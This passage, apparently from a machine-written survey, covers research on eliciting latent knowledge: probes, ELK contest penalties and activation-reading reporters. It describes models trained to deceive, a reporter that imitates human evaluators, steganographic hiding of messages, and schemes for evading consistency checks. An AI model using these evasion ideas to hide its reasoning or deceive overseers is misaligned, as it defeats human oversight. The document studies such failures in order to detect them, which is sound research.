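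There is evidence that networks do not always learn their teacher's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment by Burns and colleagues (2023), who trained a model at the level of GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of GPT-2. The student recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between the two, although its training rewarded it for matching the weaker model's answers, errors included. Later papers variously suggest that the student has more capacity or stronger regularisation than its teacher, or that training stops before it absorbs the teacher's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites theoretical work in which students surpass their teachers when they cannot fit the teachers' mistakes, and a finding that the gain correlates with how much student and teacher disagree.

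These results support the optimists only where the errors are hard to learn. The mistakes of a much smaller network may look almost random to a large one. A reporter that starts as a language model was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it may predict human mistakes much more easily. If the benefit comes from failing to fit the errors, longer training and larger reporters could remove it.

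### Probes trained on trusted answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested a simple kind of reporter on models that give wrong answers. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for instance, the model learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

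Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts, where the right answer is also the answer the model gives, so a probe could learn to track either. The two differ in Bob's prompts. The researchers measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the ranking is always backwards. They rescaled the results so that 0% matches a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers and 100% matches a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. The best method reached 89% on Bob's prompts, and 75% when it was trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

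Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Two unsupervised methods, which look for a direction in the activations that separates statements from their negations, rarely followed the output but were less accurate. Both scored 54% on the hard questions, and training them on all the data, including Bob's prompts, lowered one score to 15% and the other to 36%.

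This result is encouraging for the optimists, but a linear probe is a very limited reporter. It gets no text as input and cannot compute what a human would conclude, so it could act as a human simulator only if the strong model had already computed the human's answer. In this experiment, the alternative to reporting the truth was reporting the model's own output, and all of the training labels were correct.

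Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the same ambiguity in a small game. A prompt tells a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. Jayabahu trained probes on conversations with allies, where the true bit and the prescribed answer are always identical, a condition the paper calls *perfect aliasing*. A 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 had learned from rewards to answer every rival falsely. On its conversations with rivals, the probes at the final layer had an average AUROC of 0.006, so they ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the true bit could still be read from them. Someone who took the first probes for truth detectors might have wrongly concluded that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

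The layer mattered, as it did in the quirky models. At earlier layers, probes trained only on allies also reached 1.000. Two models that gave all rivals the same answer, whatever the bit, did not produce reversed rankings even at the final layer. Another test, on Llama 3.1 8B, compared two probes that differed only in the system prompt used for their training examples. Both were perfect on new conversations with allies, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Perfect accuracy on trusted questions therefore did little to predict how either probe would behave elsewhere.

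The probes that scored 1.000 had about twice as many training examples, and they needed true labels for the deceptive conversations. The SmartVault's owners could not supply such labels. The prompt also states the bit, so these probes may have recovered a copy of the input. In versions of the game where the model had to infer the bit, no model deceived rivals reliably.

Evidence on other kinds of questions is mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements also worked on multiple-choice questions and summaries. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes transferred well among simple factual tasks but poorly to harder ones, regardless of prompt format.

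Another possibility is to train without human labels, which avoids copying the errors in them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a method that uses no external labels. It did as well as training on correct labels for school mathematics problems and a test of truthfulness, and better than training on crowdsourced judgements of which responses were more helpful. But *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that such methods, and methods trained only on easy examples, lose accuracy when another feature is more prominent than the one the researchers want. When the researchers wanted labels for sexually explicit comments, almost every method produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. In a model trained on human writing, what a human would say could also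 be a prominent feature, and it would still be there if the reporter were trained without human labels.

### What theorems say about honest answers

Friedl and colleagues formalized the problem using *causal influence diagrams*. These are like the Bayes nets above, but some nodes represent an agent's decisions and others the reward. In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects the measurements, but nobody records it, so the reward cannot depend on it directly.

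The agent has its own model of the world, $\mathcal M^A$, which may differ from the true one. Write $\mathbf{pa}^D$ for what the agent observes when it answers. An answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is *honest* if the agent considers no other value more probable:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal M^A}(Y=y\mid \mathbf{pa}^D)\;\ge\;\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal M^A}(Y=\hat y\mid \mathbf{pa}^D)\quad\text{for every }\hat y$$

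Honesty therefore means giving one's best guess, whether or not it is true. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the honest answers are exactly the true ones if the agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer. So an evaluator who always knew the truth could encourage honesty by rewarding true answers.

Real evaluators make mistakes, and one theorem covers mistakes that the agent can learn to predict. A mistake is *learnable* if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the most likely truth. If such mistakes occur in training, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest. Such an agent is an *evaluation simulator*, which generalises the human simulator to any kind of evaluator.

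Under this definition, access to the activations can itself make dishonesty earn more reward than honesty. Suppose again that the labels for the earlier 10,000 questions copy the appearance. If a reporter has only the text, its best guess at the truth is the appearance, so it can match every label and still be honest. If it also receives activations that reveal the truth, its best guess differs from the label on the 100 misleading questions. To get the highest reward, it must then give 100 answers that contradict its best guess.

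This explains why Christiano's two-headed proposal required only that the labels contain no mistake the model could detect. If a chair is hidden from both the labeller and the network, the resulting miscount gives the network no incentive to answer dishonestly.

In the other main theorem, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that behave optimally in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. This is because rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator make the same behaviour optimal in training. An agent that pursues agreement therefore does as well as an honest one until it reaches a situation where the evaluator would be wrong. The theorem doesn't give a probability for this outcome.

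Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. This excludes the mismatch that made the strategy of adopting the best world-model fail, so the problem may be harder with real networks. But the impossibility result applies only to indifferent strategies, which are those that could produce either agent as far as the developers know. To avoid this result, developers need a reason to expect that training will end at the direct translator. The reporter's answers in training cannot provide that reason, because the human simulator would give the same answers.

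## Penalties and bottlenecks meant to favour honest reading

If the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, developers can still choose between them based on how each computes its answers. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only training strategies that depend on behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) announced a contest for ways of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The organisers suspected that better data would not be enough, and that the loss would have to depend on the model's structure as well as its answers.

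Christiano and colleagues, whose work the same organisation published, had already examined several losses of this kind. Each adds a penalty to the loss on the reporter's answers:

$$\mathcal L(\theta_R)=\mathbb E\big[\ell_H(q,R(q,z))+\lambda\,\Omega(q,z,\theta_R)\big]$$

Here $q$ is a question, $z$ is a sample of the predictor's internal variables, $R(q,z)$ is the reporter's answer and $\theta_R$ is the reporter's weights. The term $\ell_H$ is zero when a human judges the answer good, $\Omega$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its strength. If the labels contain no errors, $\ell_H$ is zero for both reporters, and the one with the smaller penalty has the lower loss. If the difference between the penalties is large enough, that reporter would still have the lower loss even with a few wrong labels.

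Christiano and colleagues judged each penalty by its worst case. Their "builder" proposes a training method, and their "breaker" describes a world in which that method would produce a dishonest reporter. That world must be possible but need not be likely, so a penalty that fails this test might still work on many real networks.

The penalties apply to the reporter's training, not the predictor's. A reply in the comments under *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains why with rough numbers. If a reporter costs 10% as much to train as the predictor, doubling the reporter's cost adds only another 10% of the predictor's training cost. Forcing the predictor itself to use human concepts could make its predictions much worse, and competitors who didn't do this would have a better system.

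### Complexity

The human simulator has to contain the human's whole model of the world, because it uses that model to draw its conclusions. The direct translator needs only a rule for each human concept that appears in the questions. A penalty on complexity, such as the squared size of the reporter's weights, might therefore favour translation. The advantage should be greatest if developers train a separate reporter for one narrow question, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

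But the human's model has a fixed size, while the translation rules get longer as the predictor's description of the world moves further from the human's. Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. The humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and explain these counts with a few types of object, such as one that moves diagonally. To report where such an object is, the translator must store the object's exact pattern of cells, which takes space in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator mostly needs the rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the simulator is simpler and has the lower penalty.

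### Computation time

A penalty on computation time sets $\Omega$ equal to the time $T_R$ that the reporter takes to answer:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{time}}(\theta_R)=\mathbb E\big[\ell_H(q,R(q,z))+\lambda\,T_R(q,z)\big]$$

In practice, developers would calculate this time from the reporter's architecture instead of measuring it with a clock, so that gradient descent could reduce it. The reporter's weights would also have to control how long it computes.

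The predictor infers what is happening in the scene before the reporter runs, so the direct translator can look up the result. The human simulator has to start again from the video and run inference in the human's model, even to answer a simple question. A more capable predictor does more inference that the translator can reuse.

However, looking things up takes longer in a larger predictor. Suppose that a predictor has $10^{13}$ variables and that an honest answer requires reading one in a thousand of them, at one step each. Translation then takes $10^{10}$ steps. If the human's model has $10^9$ variables and a typical training question takes five passes through it, simulation takes $5\times10^9$ steps, so the penalty favours simulation. If a tenth of the questions needed 1,000 passes instead, the average would rise to about $10^{11}$ steps, and translation would take fewer steps. Which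 method the penalty favours therefore depends on how hard the training questions are for the simulator, though the sizes used here are only illustrative.

Suitable questions are hard to find. Many inference problems, such as deciphering an encrypted message, are too hard for anyone to solve quickly, but the predictor cannot solve them either, so they give the translator no advantage. The predictor must already have answered the questions, a human must be able to label them with confidence, and the simulator must have no shortcut for answering them. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out such a dataset and left the possibility open for further research.

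### Variables that the predictor computes late

The predictor computes the predicted video last. The human simulator needs this video, while the direct translator can use variables computed earlier, such as those for the diamond's position. Developers could therefore let the reporter choose which activations to read and penalise it for all the computation that went into them. They would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, it could read only the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work without penalty.

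Christiano and colleagues combine the two charges by changing what the reporter receives. Instead of $z$, it gets the random noise $\varepsilon$ that the predictor used to sample $z$, together with the first part of the video $v$ and the actions $u$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{early}}(\theta_R)=\mathbb E\big[\ell_H(q,R(q,\varepsilon,v,u))+\lambda\,T_R(q,\varepsilon,v,u)\big]$$

To use one of the predictor's variables, the reporter now has to recompute it. A late variable takes longer because the reporter must first compute everything it depends on.

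Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, steals the diamond and leaves, and the screen rips much later. A person would believe the diamond was safe unless the screen ripped, so the human simulator has to continue its computation until it determines whether that happens. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as its computation reaches the theft, so the penalty favours honesty in this case.

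In the counterexample, a more careful robber tampers with the camera before stealing anything. From then on, the camera will always show the diamond in its place, and no person could find a clue that anything is wrong. The robber will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. At the moment of the tampering, it is already clear that people will not believe the diamond was stolen, even though it is not yet clear whether the robber will take it.

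A reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be in the room or people will believe that it is. In training, where people's beliefs are correct, this rule gives the right answers, and it sometimes finishes sooner than a search for evidence about the diamond alone. With the careful robber, it answers "yes" right after the tampering, before the theft. The penalty makes a reporter rely less on the finished video, but what people will believe can be settled long before the video is complete.

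This dishonest reporter still contains something useful, because part of its rule looks for the diamond itself. If developers knew which shortcuts a reporter would use, they could search for a translator that scores well when combined with those shortcuts, then remove the shortcuts and keep the translator. Developers usually will not know, so Christiano and colleagues suggested imitative generalisation. People with AI assistance would try to minimise the penalised loss themselves, using learned information that might include the translation rules. Developers could then ask the same people to stop using shortcuts and give their best answers. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that better penalties could make a typical dishonest reporter depend on translation in this way.

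### Reporters that work with many predictors

A direct translator interprets the variables of one particular predictor. It might check for a diamond by testing whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce nonsense in a predictor that uses those variables for something else. A human simulator only needs to find the video, so it works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. This suggests penalizing reporters that work with many predictors.

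Nobody can count all the predictors that a reporter would work with, so the proposed algorithm measures how easily training can find a simpler one. Let $\theta_P$ be the weights of the real predictor, and let $C(\theta)$ measure how implausible the reporter's answers look when it reads a predictor with weights $\theta$. The penalty is

$$\Omega=L(\theta_P)-\min_\theta L(\theta)+\lVert\theta_R\rVert^2,\qquad L(\theta)=C(\theta)+\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

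The difference between the first two terms is the complexity of the real predictor beyond what the reporter's answers require. It should be large for a human simulator, which can give plausible answers with a much simpler predictor. It should be small for a direct translator, because knowing how human concepts appear in the predictor reveals much of how the predictor works. As in Christiano's two-headed proposal, the bits used for translation also help to specify something else, in this case the predictor.

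A human simulator can avoid this penalty by memorising what the real predictor looks like. Before answering, it checks a few of the predictor's variables at random and gives nonsense answers if they are not as expected, so it works with only one predictor. Memorising the predictor is easy if it is large but has a short description, like a simulation of billions of atoms that all obey the same simple laws. This counterexample may fail because the predictor must also contain information about how the world starts out, including a great deal of human psychology, which is hard to describe briefly. Christiano and colleagues didn't expect this to save the proposal but considered the question unsettled.

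Two contest entries tried to fix the penalty by extending it to reporters that developers could easily modify to work with many predictors. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022), a human simulator could still avoid the penalty if its program were scrambled so thoroughly that adapting it would be as hard as building a new one. Such scrambling also defeats attempts to detect a simulator by training another model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations.

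### Inconsistent answers across scenes

The human simulator answers questions about each scene separately, giving the answer a person would find most convincing. Developers could compare a reporter's answers across many scenes. If tampering occurs in two almost identical scenes but is obvious in only one, a reporter that mentions it only in the obvious case may be repeating what people can see.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a statistical sign. Suppose the SmartVault repeatedly accesses one location in memory, which looks harmless but corrupts nearby memory and can disable the camera. The predictor models this effect and assigns tampering a 49% probability, while a human who notices the same actions assigns it 1%. Both assign a 1% probability to the SmartVault stopping the robber. The predictor's total probability that the diamond will look safe is therefore about 50%, compared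 with about 2% for the human.

When the diamond looks safe, the human simulator infers either tampering or a successful defence. These are equally likely in the human's model, so each appears in about a quarter of the simulator's answers. They almost never appear together, because either one is enough to explain the video.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
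| Diamond successfully defended | 1% | 25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |
| Both, in the reporter's answers | 0.5% | Close to 0% |

A penalty on unexplained negative correlations like this one would favour the direct translator. To avoid the penalty, a dishonest reporter would have to keep its answers consistent with those it gives in other scenes, without knowing which scenes the developers will compare. Complexity theory gives some reason to think this would be difficult. A questioner with little computing power can verify far more by questioning two powerful parties who cannot communicate than by questioning one, because the two have great difficulty keeping a false story consistent.

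But a reporter could start with the human simulator's answers, search for correlations that would look suspicious and adjust the answers to remove them. To do this, it must identify where the human's model is wrong. Running the full predictor many times to find these errors would take a lot of computation, but a model only twice the size of the human's might reveal enough of them, and the predictor could be a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far from watertight" and thought it quite possible that some consistency check would make honesty require much less computation than cheating.

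### Answers that vary with the internal states

The contest ran in January and February 2022 and drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample the organisers had already listed.

Some entrants tried to exploit the fact that the human simulator gives the same answers whether the diamond is safe or has been stolen undetectably. They proposed that developers reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's state changes.

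A human simulator can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a *random seed*, the number from which a computer generates random-looking numbers. It works out which situations a person would consider possible after watching the video, then uses the digits of the state to pick one. If a person would think there was a 2% chance of tampering in each of 10,000 scenes, this reporter would report tampering in about 200 of them, but its choice of scenes would be unrelated to where the tampering happened.

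In the detailed SmartVault example, the states did not help the simulator imitate human labels, but here the reward gives it a reason to read them. Its answers would then change if someone altered the states, even though the answers reveal nothing about what the states represent. A reward for variation can therefore establish only that a reporter uses the states. Using the state as a seed takes little more computation than ordinary simulation, so it can still take much less than translation. These entries received at most honourable mentions.

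### Answers that help a second AI

Many entries proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI whose computing power is too limited to decipher an arbitrary code. In the most common version, the second AI uses the answers to guess the predictor's activations. In others, it predicts future observations, or tries to tamper with the sensors or defend them. These schemes reward *usable* information about the state, and a naive random-seed reporter would provide little of it.

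A *knowledge bottleneck* makes the predictor depend on the answers. One part of the network observes the first half of the video and answers questions about the scene. Another part has to predict the second half by asking such questions. If the answering part simulated a human, its answers would leave out everything a person would miss, and the predictions would get worse on scenes that require superhuman understanding. Honest answers should therefore lower the prediction loss. However, the network may predict less well than one without a bottleneck, especially if the answers must be short.

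The two parts of the network could still communicate in code, using *steganography* (hiding a message in something that looks ordinary). The reporter could choose between phrasings that mean the same thing, or give arbitrary answers to questions that people cannot check. Suppose there are 1,000 such yes/no questions and the true answer to 10% of them is "yes". If the answers are otherwise unpredictable, honest ones carry about 469 bits of information, while a code that uses "yes" and "no" equally often can carry 1,000. The code is then more useful to the second AI, although its answers are false as statements about the vault.

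Restricting the wording of answers would stop a reporter from hiding messages in its phrasing, and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another would make them harder to invent freely. But the reporter might still encode information in details that nothing else in the scene determines, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers can leave out irrelevant questions like that one, but they need to ask whether someone has tampered with the camera, and when people cannot tell from the video, the reporter could encode information in that answer too. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to proposals that only this stronger form of steganography could defeat, because the reporter would need an efficient way to hide messages in consistent stories.

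Training the reporter instead to give answers useful to a human would favour the human simulator over an honest reporter. The human simulator has access to the whole predicted video, and its answers describe a world that would produce this video if the human's beliefs were correct. A person who reasons from those answers will predict the video well.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since applied a version of this idea to real language models. They train their natural language autoencoders by reconstruction, much as in the most common contest entry, but the reporter writes a free-form description instead of answering questions.

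### Compressing the states

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately an entrant known as "P", proposed reducing what the reporter receives. A compressor turns the predictor's state into a shorter summary that must be enough to answer a large set of questions. Training penalises the compressor for the length of the summary, or for how well another model can reconstruct the video from it. If this worked, the reporter would receive enough information to tell whether the diamond was there, but too little to predict what a person watching the video would think.

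However, the compressor could simulate the human before it writes the summary. It would work out what a person would conclude from the video and record only those answers, in as few bits as possible. This summary is even shorter than an honest one because it omits everything about the state that has no meaning for a human. Another model could not reconstruct the video from it, but the answers would still contain the human's mistakes.

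It is less clear that a compressor could do this with realistic computing power. The simplest method would have to consider every possible world to find the best code. Some settings allow approximations that need less computation, but direct translation might still be the best practical method. The Alignment Research Center expected the best practical compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate humans in others.

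### Changing the states to test the answers

Abram Demski's entry uses the reporter to intervene in the predictor's computation. A person chooses a scene and asks for a different answer to one question, for example that the diamond is gone after ten minutes. An algorithm finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give this answer. It then reruns the later stages of the predictor, and the person checks whether the reporter's answers to other questions are plausible.

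If the reporter is a direct translator, the algorithm has to change the variables that represent the diamond, and the consequences follow when the predictor runs again. If the reporter is a human simulator, the algorithm may only need to remove the diamond from the video at minute ten. The predictor still represents the diamond as being in the room, so the diamond might reappear at minute eleven, which would look strange. If the test worked, it would show that the reporter reads the same variables the predictor uses to work out what happens next.

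The test is easiest to carry out if each answer depends on a small, fixed part of the state, but a predictor need not be organised that way. Without that structure, a dishonest reporter could treat one part of the state as a signal. It would simulate a human as before unless the signal changed, in which case it would read the change as a message such as "pretend that the diamond is gone" and simulate a human who believes this. Writing the message takes a much smaller change than removing the diamond from the predictor's model of the world, so the algorithm will select the message, and the resulting answers will all be plausible. Adding noise to the state could erase a short message, but the reporter might repeat it in many places.

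Related operations are common in research on real networks. Tom McGrath, who has studied how the game-playing program AlphaZero represents human concepts, commented that attempts to solve ELK often reinvented existing methods, including causal interchange interventions. Researchers use these interventions to test an explanation of a trained network by copying activations from one run into another and checking whether the output changes as expected. Demski instead proposed using such changes to train the reporter.

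### Other contest entries

The remaining proposals use other differences between translation and simulation.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise answers that change abruptly when the state changes slightly | A person's conclusion flips once a theft is just too fast to see, but the truth does not | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change to the state and a large one to the world |
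| Let the reporter read only a small, fixed part of the state | That part may contain the answer without the video | The predictor may not keep a given fact in any fixed place |
| Train many reporters, each on a random part of the state | Some parts may allow translation but not simulation | If simulation needs fewer activations, almost every part that allows translation also allows simulation |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Updating an honest reporter may take a smaller change than replacing it | The predictor may begin to represent the world in a new way, which is easier to cover with a human simulator |
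| Let the predictor hand over work to a model that reasons like a human | The model can help only if it gets a useful description | The predictor can invent a scene containing a computer that runs the calculation it needs |
| Train in simulations where developers know the truth | The labels are correct even for undetectable tampering | Sufficiently realistic simulations are too hard to build, and honesty may not carry over to the real world |

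Another suggestion was to train a model to imitate increasingly careful evaluators, then ask it for the answer of an even better one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) presents a similar method for language models. The model learns to respond to different levels of oversight during training, and is then asked for the response that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The contest organisers' objection also applies here. A model could learn to predict an extremely careful evaluator who still misses some tampering, or respond unpredictably to a level of care absent from its training.

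### Ideas that remained open

Christiano and colleagues first thought the hard part would be finding *any* loss that prefers the direct translator. After working through the penalties, they believed several could handle the simplest version of the problem. They were no longer sure whether they faced a fundamental obstacle or only a series of technical ones.

Christiano and colleagues' favourite remaining idea was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. In a simple case, the predictor might have a neuron for each of these facts and a strong connection between them, which would explain why the direct translator's answers agree. The human simulator's answers agree because it searches for a story that fits the video. A penalty on complicated explanations might then favour translation, but they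 had no definition of an explanation they could use in a loss.

The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, describes a related approach that looks for predictions that arise for unusual reasons. The aim is to distinguish when the predictor predicts that the diamond will stay from when it predicts that the diamond will only appear to stay.

If a powerful AI arrived before anyone had found a solution, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different data and combinations of penalties, and reject any plan if even one of them reported tampering. A penalty that only sometimes produces a direct translator would still be useful, because one honest reporter could be enough. A reporter that gives a warning where a person would see nothing wrong is probably not just simulating a human. But this inference fails if training rewards reporters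 for alarming answers or for disagreeing with one another. A reporter that uses the state as a random seed would also raise false alarms.

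## Training tasks that cannot be done without the activations

The ELK contestants tried to separate two reporters that could both fit the training answers. Researchers who train reporters for real language models usually start more simply, by asking for something the reporter can't work out from the text it has. The best loss is then high without the activations and low with them, so the reporter has to read the activations to do well. But the loss doesn't depend on which feature of the activations the reporter uses, and each of these tasks also rewards something other than honest reporting.

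### Questions about hidden instructions

For LatentQA, Pan and colleagues hid an instruction from the reporter. A typical example starts with a *control*, such as "Be a pirate", followed by an ordinary user message, such as "What color is the sky?" The strong model, Llama 3 8B, reads both. The reporter gets only the activations over the user message and a question such as "How will the assistant speak?", and it has to produce the answer "Like a pirate". The loss is the usual one for imitation training:

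$$\mathcal L=-\sum_t\log p_R(a_t\mid a_{<t},\,q,\,H_S)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of the supplied answer, $H_S$ denotes the activations over the user message, and $p_R$ is the probability the reporter assigns.

The task works because each token in a language model draws on the tokens before it, so the activations over "What color is the sky?" contain traces of the pirate. Pan and colleagues also trained on activations over the control itself, but found that a reporter that always has these can take a shortcut by reading the instruction, because the activation at each word's position still contains the vector for that word. They therefore removed the control's activations from part of the data. They read the activations from layer 15 and inserted them at the reporter's first layer, which left the reporter as many layers as possible to process them.

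The dataset has 16,732 examples, far fewer than later datasets, but the reporter learned to recover information that was missing from the visible conversation. In one test, the strong model had a hidden system prompt with instructions to act as a famous person. In one case, when asked for a sentence containing the word "antidote", it wrote about a codebreaker and encryption, which would suit either Alan Turing or Claude Shannon. The reporter, which had only the activations over the user's message, correctly described Shannon's discovery. Across the whole test, the reporter was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4, which had both the user's message and the reply.

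Like any task that withholds text, this one rewards text inversion. Another problem is that the labels may not match Llama's own behavior. Llama did not always follow the controls, so Pan and colleagues had OpenAI's o1-preview, a more capable model, write the replies and the answers. The answers therefore describe what a model that follows the controls would do. If Llama was told to talk like a pirate but was going to ignore the instruction, the loss would still reward the answer "Like a pirate".

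### Predicting nearby text

Karvonen and colleagues kept the questions about hidden instructions and added two more kinds of training data for their Activation Oracles. One kind turns seven classification datasets into yes/no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. The other takes the activations from a stretch of 1 to 20 tokens and asks the reporter for up to 20 tokens just before or after it. The two stretches never overlap, so the reporter cannot succeed by copying the tokens whose activations it receives. These examples need no labels, so they can be made from any text. The full dataset has about a million examples. All three tasks use the same cross-entropy loss as LatentQA.

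The reporter receives the activations through the addition rule described earlier, which Karvonen and colleagues applied after the reporter's second layer. They added the strong model's vectors to the reporter's activations because replacing those activations made them grow excessively during training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) doubled the length of the added vectors, which barely changed the overall results but raised a score for avoiding hallucinations from 79% to 85%. They suggest that language models tend to give every token similar weight, whereas here a few placeholders contain all the information the reporter needs.

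Karvonen and colleagues tested their reporters on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. The reporters had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. In one test, twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B were trained to play Taboo, a game in which a player gives hints about a word without saying it. From activations on prompts that did not contain the word, the reporter named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best interpretability baseline. In another test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model followed side constraints written in base64, a standard encoding, and never revealed them. The reporter identified the constraint 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best interpretability baseline.

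The Taboo result is the better evidence against text inversion, because the secret word was in the model's weights and not in its prompt. The side constraint was in the prompt in encoded form, so a reporter that recovered the encoded text could in principle decode it. The comparison also leaves out methods that do not look inside the model, and the reporters matched or beat the best of these on two of the three secret-keeping tasks. The reporters also made many wrong guesses, and because they had not been trained to express doubt, they often answered even when their confidence was low.

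Predicting nearby tokens rewards text inversion directly, because the target is text. This task makes up about 60% of the training mixture, and *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) traces many of the reporters' apparent successes to it. But the task also made the reporters better at other tasks. When Karvonen and colleagues held the number of training examples at 400,000, reporters trained with it did better on most tests than reporters trained without it. This may be because a reporter has to learn to decode activations in general before it can answer specific questions about them, and predicting text gives it a lot of practice.

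A further problem with web text, according to Bauer and colleagues, is that someone other than the strong model wrote the continuation, so a reporter can predict it from the earlier text without learning much about what the strong model was computing. They also think many LatentQA answers are hard to find in the activations, in which case training encourages the reporter to guess.

They designed a replacement for the LatentQA questions that uses the strong model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cuts a chain of thought in two and writes a question about the second part. It is told to choose a question that is hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The reporter receives activations from the first part only. On a set of tests where 0 is chance, replacing the LatentQA questions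 with these raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Predicting tokens in the strong model's own writing, instead of in web text, raised it to 0.274. All the changes together, including activations from five layers instead of one, raised it to 0.435.

A reporter can also do well on the new questions by predicting how the reasoning will continue. It starts as a copy of the strong model, so it may need only the text of the first part, which it can recover from the activations. Bauer and colleagues once trained a comparison model on the text alone and saw similar performance, but they were too unsure of the result to present it as strong evidence. Some of the second part depends on random draws that the strong model has not yet made, so the loss rewards plausible guesses on questions about it.

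### Recovering a withheld prompt

An agent that reads documents and uses tools may follow many instructions at once, some of which an attacker may have planted. *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) trains a reporter to list all of these instructions. The reporter receives activations from the last 128 tokens of the reply written by the strong model, Qwen3.5-9B. It does not receive the strong model's prompt, the prompt's activations or a question, so the reply activations are the only input that changes between examples.

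The reporter first learns by imitation to reproduce a reference list of the instructions in the prompt. This loss penalises a correct instruction in different words, and it does not single out the mistakes that matter most, which are missing instructions and invented ones. Gressel and colleagues therefore continue with reinforcement learning. The reporter writes several lists for the same activations, another language model judges them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The reward for a list is

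$$r=\text{coverage}-0.4\times\text{hallucination}-P_{\text{len}}$$

Coverage is the share of the reference instructions that the list contains, and hallucination is the share of listed items that have no support. The penalty $P_{\text{len}}$ applies only to lists shorter than half the reference length or longer than one and a half times that length. The finished reporter averaged a reward of 0.754, compared with 0.532 for the best earlier method. The earlier methods were at a disadvantage because their developers had not trained them to produce such lists.

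This reward encourages guessing. Suppose a prompt contains four instructions and the reporter has listed three of them correctly, for a reward of 0.75. Adding a guess raises the reward to 1 if the guess is right and lowers it to 0.65 if it is wrong. Guessing therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above about 29%. Gressel and colleagues deliberately gave coverage the greater weight, because a person can check a listed item but won't notice a hidden instruction that the reporter missed.

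The reward also depends on the prompt and not on what the strong model does with it, so the reporter gets full credit for reporting an instruction that the strong model read and ignored. The judge accepts unstated goals, such as being polite, if the prompt, the context or the reply supports them. If the strong model had formed a goal that left no trace in any of these, an honest report of that goal would count as a hallucination and lower the reward. The task also allows text inversion, because a reporter could recover the reply from the activations and infer the instructions that produced it. This should work less well for prohibitions, which may leave little trace in the reply.

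### Passing the activations through a list of concepts

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, divide the reporter into two networks. The encoder sees the strong model's activations but not the question, and the decoder sees the question but not the activations. For each token, the encoder passes on only a short list of concepts:

$$a'=W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a+b\big)$$

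The encoder compares the activation $a$ with 32,768 learned directions, which are the concepts. $\mathrm{TopK}$ keeps the 16 strongest matches and sets the rest to zero. The matrix $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the result back into a vector, which the decoder receives much as it would a word. Since the encoder does not receive the question, it has to select concepts useful for many questions.

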